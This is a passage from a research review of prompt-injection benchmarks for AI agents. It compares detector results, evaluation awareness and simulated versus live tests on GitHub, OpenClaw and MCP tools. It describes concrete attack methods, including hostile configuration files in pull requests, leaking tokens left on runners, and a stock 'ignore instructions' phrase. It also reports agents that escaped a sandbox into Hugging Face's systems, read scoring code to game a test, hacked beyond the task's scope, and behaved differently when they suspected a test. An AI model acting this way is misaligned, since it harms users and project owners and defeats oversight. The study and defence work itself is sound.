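The 28.0% attack success rate against PIGuard is an average over environments with rates of 56.3% (banking), 15.2% (chat) and 8.6% (travel). Banking produced about three-quarters of the successes. In a published example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payload is written as a payment notice. It contains no obvious command, so PIGuard lets it through. The payload also replaces the items on the real bill, a fault in AgentDojo that Bhagwatkar and colleagues had repaired. This left the agent with only the attacker's bill to pay,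 and the attack might have been harder if the real one had still been there.

Attack success also depended on the user's request. AutoDojo's payloads succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of cases when the request left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list, and in 17.3% when the request specified the action and all its details. The first figure comes from only four user tasks, but the difference makes sense because an attacker can add an ordinary-looking item to a list the user has asked the agent to follow.

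More rounds of rewriting raised the ASR against PIGuard modestly. It was 26.0% with two rounds instead of six, and 30.8% with twelve. Giving the attacking model PIGuard's internal scores reduced the rate to 23.4%, apparently because the model focused on passing the filter and wrote payloads that were worse at influencing the agent. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Ma and colleagues cite, stronger attackers with full knowledge of each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences based on prompts or filters.

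Developers could train a detector on AutoDojo's payloads, but an attacker could then rerun the search against the improved detector. AutoDojo also provides a library of finished payloads, but anyone who tests a new defence only against that library is using fixed test data again.

### An attack phrase that stopped helping

One of InjecAgent's payloads may have gone out of date. The benchmark's emphatic version adds an order to ignore earlier instructions. This order raised attack success rates when Zhan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, but lowered the rate against GPT-4o when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it in 2025. Qwen3 32B also resisted the emphatic wording better than the plain wording.

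The 2025 results for an injection detector fit the researchers' suspicion that recent models have learned to ignore such obvious attacks. Without the detector, GPT-4o's ASR was 8.3% with the plain wording and 3.8% with the emphatic one. With the detector, the rates fell to 3.1% and zero. The extra phrase may now make the attack easier for both models and detectors to recognise.

The phrase still raised the ASR for Llama 3.3 70B in the same 2025 tests. The 2024 and 2025 results also come from different models, and possibly from different prompts and surrounding software. To measure ageing properly, researchers would have to run older and newer versions of the same model in one setup, with both wordings. Even then, a newer model might do better because it is more capable, without any training on that phrase.

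AutoDojo's results also suggest that newer models do more than recognise old phrases. With no defence, GPT-5.4-mini had an ASR of 6.9% under the stock attack and 8.7% under the new payloads. If its resistance depended on the stock wording, the new payloads should have done much better. Changing the attacker's goal may matter more for such models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was far more vulnerable to the near-target attacks of Gong and colleagues than to attacks with an unrelated goal.

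### Have models memorised the emails?

These results are good evidence that stock payloads have become a weak test of many filters and detectors. They do not show that any system has memorised the rest of the benchmark, such as the invented inbox, bank transactions or personal websites. A detector that has learned the style of a stock attack would recognise that attack even in an unpublished email, and an agent that knew every email in AgentDojo's inbox might still obey a new payload in one of them.

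Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on memorisation. They tested GPT-4.1 and concluded that it was unlikely to have memorised AgentDojo's data. Memorisation tests typically give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it can supply the rest. A negative result is reassuring, but a model can still benefit from having been trained on a text that it cannot recite.

PromptArmor was also tested with GPT-3.5, which is older than AgentDojo, as its filter. The attack success rate was 6.84%, compared with 54.53% without a defence, so the method does not need a model that could have trained on the benchmark. But GPT-3.5 missed 15.74% of contaminated tool outputs, while GPT-4.1 missed 0.13%. That difference could come from GPT-4.1's greater capability or from its exposure to similar attacks during training, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

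Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded, mainly from dates, that there was no contamination. They give October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data and December 2023 for Llama 3.3. The first saved version of AgentDojo's code dates from February 2024, and they give June 2024 as the benchmark's release. To check further, they replaced the GPT-4o filter with Llama 3.3 and then GPT-4 Turbo, and the ASR on AgentDojo stayed below 1% with both.

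That conclusion is too strong. They also tested Qwen3 models from 2025 but give no cut-off dates for them. A cut-off date usually describes the main training text, and later training on instructions and safety examples could include newer material. Most importantly, cut-off dates cannot rule out training on attacks of the same style, because attacks that tell a model to ignore earlier instructions were well known by 2022.

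A better test would keep the payloads and replace the emails around them with new ones of the same length, topic and difficulty. An agent that had memorised the original emails should then score differently. Neither team ran this comparison. AutoDojo's results on AgentDyn are close to it, because Ma and colleagues used the same type of stock attack there. With GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard's ASR was 0.0% on AgentDojo and 6.6% on AgentDyn, and all the successful attacks on AgentDyn were in its daily-chores environment. But AgentDyn also has different tasks, tools and attacker goals, so the increase is only weak evidence of memorised emails.

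### Tuning and selective publication

Tuning is hard to detect from outside because authors rarely publish every version they tried. One visible sign is a defence that needs different settings for different benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise PromptArmor for this, saying it uses a different system message for each benchmark. Their own Sanitizer uses the same prompt for every model and benchmark, which makes tuning to a single benchmark less likely, but the prompt could still suit a style of attack that all the benchmarks share.

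Publishing only the best result can improve a score even when all versions of a defence are equally good. In the earlier example, the ASR on AgentDojo is 10% and the 629 cases provide as much information as 238 independent ones, so the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. If a team tests 20 versions that all have a true rate of 10%, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 6.4% on average. In practice the versions would face the same cases and make some of the same mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller. The advantage would disappear if the team chose the best version and then tested it once more on new cases.

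A failed attempt to reproduce a result is a possible sign of selection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results for the defences PromptArmor, CaMeL and Melon, and used the published figures in their main comparison. When they ran PromptArmor in the chat environment, the stock attack succeeded in 8.0% of cases. Shi and colleagues had reported 0.47% across all four environments, or about three of the 629 cases. Even if all three had been among the 105 chat cases, the rate there would have been only 2.9%. The rest of the difference could come from selection, the agent's model, the version of AgentDojo, the way each team ran the defence, or chance.

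## What happens when the agent recognises the test

An agent that has never seen a benchmark's emails or payloads may still work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then handle a stranger's email more carefully than it would in a real mailbox, which would make the measured ASR too low. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, found that adding an explicit cue that the task was an evaluation lowered the ASR by 10.9 percentage points on DoomArena, a benchmark for browser agents. An unrelated cue of the same length did not lower it.

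### What gives a test away

The mock inbox with twelve emails could make an agent suspect a test. It might have no sent mail, drafts or spam. The senders might have placeholder names, or addresses at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. A search tool might return an error for every query the designers did not foresee. Everything in the account might relate to the user's task, which is rare in real mailboxes.

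Researchers have documented similar cues, mostly in coding and chat tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some from earlier work, including vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model writes the user's messages and simulated tool outputs for another. Without enough guidance, the first model could create suspiciously convenient tools and return obviously fake outputs.

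Models can also name the public benchmark a question comes from. Needham reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, correctly identified a question about stabbing a balloon as coming from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Souly and colleagues separate cues in the environment, such as a fake-looking tool output, from cues in the task itself. In an injection test, a crude payload is a task cue. It distorts the result less if real attacks are just as crude, because the agent would then be equally suspicious in deployment. Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports that two Claude 4.5 models, given harmful requests from real conversations, voiced suspicion of a test about 1% of the time.

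### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to tell whether an agent has recognised the test is to read its reasoning for remarks about being tested. Studies define such remarks differently, so their rates are hard to compare. *Trilemma* (2026) excludes figures of speech such as "a test of my judgement" and cases where the agent suspects a colleague of testing it. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a seven-point scale and gives at least a four to any explicit mention of a test or simulation, even a hedged one.

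Some remarks about being tested are also hard to find. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that a model in training had begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it. They study metagaming, a broader category than evaluation awareness that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario's story. In one test, where a model could falsify a log, further training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop voicing its suspicions.

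Researchers can show a model the record of a run and ask whether it came from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on this for agent tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the question while working. Direct questions also produce false alarms. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently classified some real coding sessions as tests.

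Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied several measures to the same runs of GPT-5.2. The simulated conversations in the table start with a real conversation and end with a newly generated response. All figures are percentages:

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
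| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100.00 | 0.000 | 29.06 |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93 | 0.000 | 1.46 |

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 recognised almost every test when asked, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The model reasoned about grading or oversight in three-quarters of the reward-hacking tests, even though the middle column shows almost no awareness in them.

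A third method is to train a probe, a small classifier that can detect signs of awareness in the model's internal activations even when the model does not express it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that these signals do not necessarily predict whether the model will mention a test or how much its output will change. The study defined awareness by the difference between benchmark questions and real chat prompts, so its probes may partly detect formatting, a shortcut like those Fomin found in injection detectors.

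### The effect on injection tests

Only Li, Chew and colleagues appear to have isolated the effect of evaluation awareness on injection ASR. They tested six frontier models on DoomArena, WASP, AgentDojo and InjecAgent in 4,608 runs. When asked, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On three of the four benchmarks, they also said unprompted that they were being tested.

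The overall ASR on DoomArena was 22.3%. If the experiment with the added cue started near that level, the cue roughly halved the rate. However, the cue was a plain announcement added to a test that the models often recognised already, so the result does not show how far the ASR would rise if they suspected nothing. The result also may not apply to benchmarks with other kinds of tools.

The researchers also built WARP, a benchmark of 50 browser tasks. Its ASR was 80.7%, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP. Rewriting the tasks for realism lowered agents' awareness of being tested. The higher ASR is weak evidence about the effect of that awareness, because WARP also uses adaptive attacks and tasks meant to be more challenging.

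### How suspicion can raise or lower the attack rate

An agent that suspects it is in a safety test has a reason to refuse a strange instruction. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that associate unprompted remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But an agent that thinks a mailbox is fake might conclude that forwarding a bank statement from it harms nobody. It could also misjudge what the test rewards and follow the payload to show that it can follow instructions.

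*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports evidence that models can behave worse when they suspect a test. Making prompts look more like real use increased refusals by 12.82% and reduced deception by up to 29.11%, with the largest reduction in Claude Opus 4.1. These were not injection tests, but they show that researchers cannot assume an artificial test will make a model look safer.

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that took more liberties after deciding that its task was a test. They reconstructed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divided the incident into four steps, built a simplified environment for each, and ran models from several companies 64 times per step.

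They report that agents frequently said they suspected a task was an evaluation or otherwise artificial. Most often, the agents thought it was testing their honesty by seeing whether they would make up an answer to an impossible task. Less often, they thought it was testing capability or creative problem-solving. The agents rarely suspected an alignment test, a suspicion that might have made them more careful.

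In one task, the model GLM 5.2 had to complete a spreadsheet of blood test results from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It noticed that the proxy server that should have fetched the files was broken. It concluded that this was a benchmark to see whether it would use the proxy, give up or invent the data, and then tried creative hacks outside the scope of the task. Across 64 runs, GLM 5.2 expressed reservations about hacking in only two, but worried about inventing data in 47. This would make sense if it thought it was taking an honesty test, although it may simply consider fabrication worse than hacking.

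In the step about asking other agents for help, some agents investigated how the test worked. They found a flaw in the sandbox service, downloaded the environment's source code and read the scoring function. They inferred that asking for help, the misbehaviour the test was meant to measure, would improve their score. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs. In another step, GLM 5.3 occasionally left warnings for other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated, so in a test with many agents, one agent's suspicion could spread to the rest.

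Slocum and colleagues think awareness of the test probably affected their results but was not the main reason for the misbehaviour. The rate of attempted cheating was close to 100%, while only some agents thought they were in a capability test. During the real incident, OpenAI's agents had also correctly recognised that they were being tested on a public benchmark, ExploitGym, but their attack still reached another company's systems. Slocum and colleagues do not report results for the same tasks without the cues that suggested a test, so how much awareness affected the results is unknown.

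### Does voiced suspicion cause the behaviour?

An agent might remark that a task looks like a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found some support for this in the training of OpenAI's o3. During training meant to improve the model's capabilities, the rate at which it voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, yet misbehaviour in many of those tests stayed about as common or increased. Kissane and colleagues made a set of coding tests much more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

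Experiments that alter the model's reasoning provide more direct evidence. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts optimised to make models underperform on purpose. The researchers replaced the reasoning behind 2,419 wrong answers with the model's reasoning from an ordinary run. In 2,402 cases (99.3%), the original reasoning had mentioned the evaluation and the replacement restored the correct answer. But the replacement also removed any decision to answer wrongly, and supplied reasoning that had already produced the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the reasoning affected the answers, but not how much the remarks about evaluation contributed.

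Another approach is to change the model's internal activations. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model voiced less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been restraining it, though the speaker says that questions about causality remain. In an injection test, suppressing these features could raise the ASR even if the agent had never suspected a test, because an agent needs to notice suspicious content to resist a hostile email.

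The cue experiment by Li, Chew and colleagues avoids that problem because it leaves the model unchanged. It is good evidence that telling an agent about a test can lower the attack success rate, but weaker evidence that an agent's own passing remark about being tested has the same effect.

### Differences between models and environments

Models differ considerably in how often they mention that they might be in a test. Souly and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Yet Opus was slightly better at identifying these tests when asked, so mentioning them less often does not mean it was easier to fool.

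In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) examined which features of an environment make models suspicious. They varied 12 factors in 11 environments, including a company mailbox and a spam filter, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They measured awareness of being tested only in models whose reasoning they could consistently read. The Claude 4.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) had the highest rates of awareness, so the researchers studied those three in more detail.

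Each change to the environment changed the odds that a model voiced awareness of the test by at most a factor of about two. For example, if a model voiced suspicion in 20% of runs, doubling the odds would raise this to about 33%. The researchers were surprised that a conflict between the AI's goals and the humans' goals did not have a larger effect, since the scenarios often discussed it at length. Subtler changes, such as a hint that humans would review the AI's actions, had about as large an effect.

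Adding irrelevant material to make a mock inbox more lifelike had only a modest effect on evaluation awareness, and only in two of the three models. Its effect on behaviour varied by developer. Anthropic's models misbehaved more in the fuller environments, Meta's misbehaved less, and Google's hardly changed. Filling an inbox with newsletters may therefore change the results for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness.

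### Making simulated tests more realistic

Rewording a scenario may not be enough to stop an agent from recognising it as a test. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* found that edits made one set of tests seem only modestly more realistic to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because deeper cues in style and structure remained.

Developers have also tried to remove such cues while a test is running. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that checks each simulated message or tool output and requests a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenarios, adding concrete background and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. In Claude models, the checker alone reduced voiced awareness of the test by a median of 37.2%, the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

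As a side effect, some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour because these now came later and among more mundane material. An injection test could have the same problem if its designer hid the payload so well that the agent never read it.

When the tested model voices suspicion, Petri can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Souly and colleagues therefore reported awareness separately for the final version of each conversation, for any version, and as an average over all versions. Counting only the final version can hide how often the model recognised the test in earlier ones.

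The researchers also built a copy of the environment in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally works. They ran ordinary tasks in it and asked models to tell the resulting sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still identified the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real sessions. The remaining cues were probably in the sabotage tasks, since the same environment had been convincing with ordinary tasks.

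Kissane and colleagues gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one test and one real session and asked which was real. The judge picked the test in 4.6% of comparisons with standard Petri and in 32.8% with the real material; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. With the real material, the judge flagged sessions as "too clean" much less often but flagged inconsistent tool outputs slightly more often, perhaps because the simulator had more details to keep consistent. Real material helped much less in a scenario where the model being tested could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate at which the judge picked the test from near zero to 15.0%, and adding real material raised it only to 19.3%.

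This measure also has weaknesses. *Measuring eval awareness* found that the verdict can depend on which session comes first, and that judges are less certain about a test when they see it beside another session.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The latest version, Petri 3.0, has a component, Dish, that runs a model with its actual system prompt and surrounding software, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

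### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI built simulated conversations from real ones. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

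Agents are harder to simulate this way because their tool outputs depend on files and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to emulate the tools, and tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the emulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and outputs, and read-only access to some services. A judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of comparisons when the emulator had these resources, up from 11.6% when it did not.

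Even convincing simulations can give inaccurate forecasts. In the ChatGPT study, the researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the deployed system.

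Outside researchers rarely have access to such records. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. WildChat contains chats rather than agents' work, so it offers little help with tool outputs.

Real records may also contain too few injection attacks to estimate an attack success rate, even in a large sample, because attacks are probably rare in ordinary use. Researchers could insert payloads into real sessions, but the agent might notice that the payloads don't belong there.

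## Comparing simulated tests with live systems

A simulation can look convincing to an agent and still give the wrong attack success rate (ASR), because the outcome also depends on the machine, accounts and permissions behind the tools. Researchers can check a simulated result by running the same attack on the real service. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) did this in *GitInject* for agents that review code on GitHub, and found that three simulators were poor at predicting which attacks would work.

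### Real workflows in temporary repositories

Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by opening a pull request. Many projects then run an automatic workflow, a list of steps that GitHub carries out on a temporary machine called a runner. One step may now be an AI agent that reviews the proposed code. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent for such jobs. The agent runs on a machine that often holds an access token for the project, and it reads code and text from strangers, so a successful attack can leak the token or get a malicious change approved.

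For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a workflow, inserts the payload and opens the pull request. GitHub executes the workflow as it would for any other project. If the attack is meant to leave a trace, such as a comment containing the token, a program looks for it. If the attack is meant to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judges the review. The researchers checked all of the language model's verdicts by hand. GitInject deletes the repository at the end of the run.

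The researchers used the GitHub workflows that the agents' developers publish, with one change. For Google's agent, they switched to a setting that gives outside contributions access to the project's secrets. Google documents this setting with a security warning.

Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven named attacks on agents from four providers, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that they rate as highly severe. The most effective attacks added a configuration file to the pull request. Coding agents look for such a file in the project and treat it as the owner's instructions, but here it came from the stranger whose code was under review. Seven of nine models followed both payloads delivered this way, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both.

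### Three simulators against the live result

The researchers wrote ten attack tasks and adapted them to three benchmarks: AgentDojo, which produces tool outputs with stored data and functions; InjecAgent, which uses prewritten replies; and ToolEmu, which uses a language model. Six of the tasks needed something that exists only on a real runner, such as a stored token. Two were attacks that a real sandbox blocks, and two were controls that a simulator can represent faithfully.

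Combining the ten tasks with five models and two user tasks gave 100 cases. The researchers kept the 69 that all three simulators could run and that had a matching live result. They call these attack channels. In live execution, 14 of the attacks succeeded and 55 failed. Each case ran five times in each simulator and gave the same verdict every time. The last row of the table is a rule that ignores the attack and always predicts failure:

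| Simulator | Live successes predicted | Live successes missed | Live failures wrongly flagged | Live failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 47 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 |
| Always "attack fails" | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 |

A table of this kind is called a confusion matrix. For AgentDojo, it gives these rates:

- False-negative rate = live successes missed ÷ all live successes = 10 ÷ 14 = 71.4%.
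- False-positive rate = live failures wrongly flagged ÷ all live failures = 8 ÷ 55 = 14.5%.
- Agreement = correct predictions ÷ all cases = (4 + 47) ÷ 69 = 73.9%.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu both had a false-negative rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%, so neither detected any working attacks. Their agreement was still 55 ÷ 69 = 79.7%, higher than AgentDojo's. Agreement is misleading here because most attacks failed, so a simulator that always predicted failure would also get 79.7%.

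AgentDojo's flags were also weak evidence that an attack would succeed on a live system. Of the 12 cases it flagged, four succeeded live. A random selection of 12 of the 69 cases would include at least four of the live successes about 20% of the time.

Comparing only the overall attack success rates would have hidden most of these errors. Across the 69 cases, the rate was 17.4% in AgentDojo (12 cases) and 20.3% in the live systems (14 cases). AgentDojo's verdict was wrong in 18 cases, but the rates were similar because its ten misses and eight false alarms nearly cancelled out.

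### Why a mock machine gives a different answer

The missed attacks depended on details that the simulators left out. At the start of a typical workflow, a standard GitHub component copies the project's code onto the runner. It uses an access token to do this, and by default it leaves the token in a settings file for later steps to use. An agent that follows a payload and reads this file will find a working credential.

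In a mock shell, no earlier step has left anything behind for a command to find. If the agent sends the same command, the mock returns an empty reply or an error, and the benchmark records a failed attack even though the agent did what the attacker wanted. ToolEmu's emulator could in principle have invented a plausible token, but Isbarov and colleagues report that the mock shell returned nothing useful in any of the three simulators.

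The scoring made this problem worse because it counted only completed attacks. WASP also counts attacks that the agent starts but cannot finish. Scoring the simulated tests this way could have caught some of the missed attacks, because the agent's attempt is visible even when the mock file is empty.

A mock can also produce false alarms when it lacks restrictions that the live system has. On a real runner, a sandbox may remove secret values from the environment before the agent's commands run, or block those commands from contacting outside servers. Without these restrictions, the agent can read the secret or send it out, and the benchmark records a successful attack that could not happen in deployment.

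GitHub's rules can also stop an attack before the agent starts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed hiding instructions in the error log of a failed software test, which a second workflow would pass to an agent that repairs code. When the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label to an unreviewed version of the software in all five runs. From an outsider's account, the repair workflow never ran, because it first checks a field that GitHub leaves blank in that case. The researchers dropped the attack from their results. The runs from the owner's account also used the live service, so testing on a real service is not enough if the tester has more privileges than the attacker would.

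### How much the error rates depend on the chosen tasks

Six of the ten tasks were chosen because they depended on the state of a real runner, which the mock shells did not have, so the false-negative rates do not estimate the share of all attacks that these simulators would miss. The simulators would probably have done better with more control tasks. Isbarov and colleagues stress that none of the three benchmarks was designed for this setting, and that adding the runner's state to a simulator would narrow the gap.

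The sample is also small. The 95% interval for AgentDojo's false-negative rate runs from 45.4% to 88.3%, and this assumes the 14 live successes are independent. They share a handful of attack tasks and models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

At least 35 of the 55 live failures came from tasks that were not designed to be blocked by a sandbox, so the paper oversimplifies when it describes all 55 as attacks that the infrastructure blocked. The two sandbox tasks can account for at most 20 failures (two attack tasks × five models × two user tasks). In the other tasks, the model may have ignored the payload or the workflow may not have stored the credential. If all eight of AgentDojo's false alarms came from the sandbox tasks, its false-positive rate on those tasks was at least 40%, compared with 14.5% overall.

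The simulated and live runs may also have used different attacks. The simulated runs used one of AgentDojo's stock attacks and the nearest equivalents in the other two benchmarks. The paper does not state that the live runs used the same wording, so part of the disagreement between the results could come from the payloads. The result is still good evidence that leaving credentials and sandboxes out of a simulation can reverse a verdict, because the researchers traced the errors to specific missing features.

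### A live agent with test accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a general-purpose assistant on a wider range of inputs. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines, on a rented virtual server and gave it test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, as well as a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker's goals included stealing wallet files, forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the firewall and transferring money.

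The benchmark has 169 cases. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects such as sent emails and wallet transactions. The table gives the ASR in percent for five models, starting with the one that had the lowest overall rate:

| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
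| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local document | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Code repository | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

The group-chat attacks worked every time because OpenClaw, by default, lets any group member address the agent and passes their messages to the model with the same label as the owner's. Emails and files get a different label that marks them as tool outputs. Zhao and colleagues found this by inspecting the agent's code after seeing the results. A simulated chat tool that returned the same messages as tool outputs would not have exposed the problem.

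These 15 cases therefore measure OpenClaw's access rules more than a model's ability to recognise an injection. They make up 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Without them, its ASR would fall from 10.7% to 1.9%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's would fall from 27.2% to 20.1%.

The totals also depend on how many cases each channel has. Email, documents and tutorials supply 150 of the 169 cases because each combines ten payload styles with five goals. Giving the five rows equal weight would raise the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 10.7% to 30.4%. Neither figure estimates the risk to a typical user, which depends on how often attackers use each channel.

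The results for code repositories are especially uncertain because they come from only four cases. In each, the payload was hostile code that ran when the agent installed or loaded a package. All four attacks succeeded, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 51%. Zhao and colleagues regard the results as a sign of a serious weakness but warn against using them to estimate how common it is. They also ran no repeats to measure chance variation and tested only one agent product.

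The platform was more realistic than the content. A script generated the user's files, and the attack emails were short templates built around a payload. The researchers chose the ten payload styles from a catalogue of 77 during pilot runs and did not revise them for each model. A live test with fixed payloads can understate the risk from an adaptive attack, just as a simulated test can.

It can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Zhao and colleagues built a defence that screens incoming text and checks each tool call against a set of rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it reduced the attack success rate to zero and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls in a separate set of harmless tasks. But they wrote seven of the rules for the resources in this test, including wallets, firewall settings and email. They say the result does not show general protection.

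LivePI did not include a simulated version of its test cases, so its results cannot show whether a simulator would have given higher or lower attack success rates, however realistic the live setup was.

### Real tools with prewritten replies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used real tools on a larger scale in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They collected 304 working tools from a public marketplace, all connected through the Model Context Protocol, and made 405 malicious versions by changing the tools' names, descriptions, parameters or replies. Agents could read and alter actual files in a workspace, and for most attacks the researchers inspected the workspace afterwards to see whether the attack had succeeded.

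Across 2,000 cases and ten models, the average attack success rate was 40.35%. Model averages ranged from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Averages varied even more by attack type, from 14.62% to 76.50%.

The most successful attack added an unnecessary tool parameter for the name of the language model. If the agent fills it in, this counts as a leak of private data in the benchmark, though the harm to most users would be slight. Injections in retrieved documents, the type closest to a hostile email, succeeded in 20% of cases on average, so the overall rate of 40.35% is of little use for judging that risk.

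Tests that ran real tools did not always use real tool outputs either. In two of the attack types, the malicious tool returned a fixed sentence instead of the information the user had asked for. The sentence was either a false error message or a message made to look as if it came from the user. The agent's later actions had real effects in the workspace, but the text that prompted them was as artificial as a prewritten reply in InjecAgent.

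Zhang and colleagues also left out marketplace tools that required payment, needed extra configuration or had unreliable connections. This made MSB practical to run, but it removed some of the errors and interruptions that deployed agents face.

"Real" has no agreed meaning in this literature. MSB's comparison table classes AgentDojo as real because the agent actually calls its functions, while Isbarov and colleagues class it as a simulator because the functions operate on invented data. It is more informative to list which parts of a test are real, such as the software, accounts, network and messages. Neither MSB nor LivePI ran its cases in a simulated environment for comparison.

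### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the effect of simulation, researchers have to run each case once in a simulated environment and once on a live system, keeping the user task, payload, model, agent software and scoring rule the same. Comparing LivePI's total with a rate from AgentDojo would mix the effect of the live system with differences in those other factors.

Researchers should choose the cases before they know the results. Nguyen and colleagues replayed in commercial coding agents only the attacks that had succeeded in a test environment, so they could not have found any that fail in the test environment but work in a product. Researchers also need to run each case repeatedly in both environments, because two runs of the same case can differ by chance.

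GitInject includes a smaller experiment that comes closer to this standard, although it compares injection points instead of environments. The experiment used identical payloads in either the pull request's description or a configuration file, keeping the model and workflow the same. In ten of 14 comparisons across the seven models that had followed the configuration-file payloads, the attack worked only from the configuration file. The difference must come from how the agent treats the two locations, because nothing else changed.

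They also moved two of the attacks to other live platforms. Each cell in the table gives the number of successes in five runs:

| Attack and location | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a flaw from the reviewer, configuration file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide a flaw from the reviewer, description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steal a token, configuration file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a token, description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

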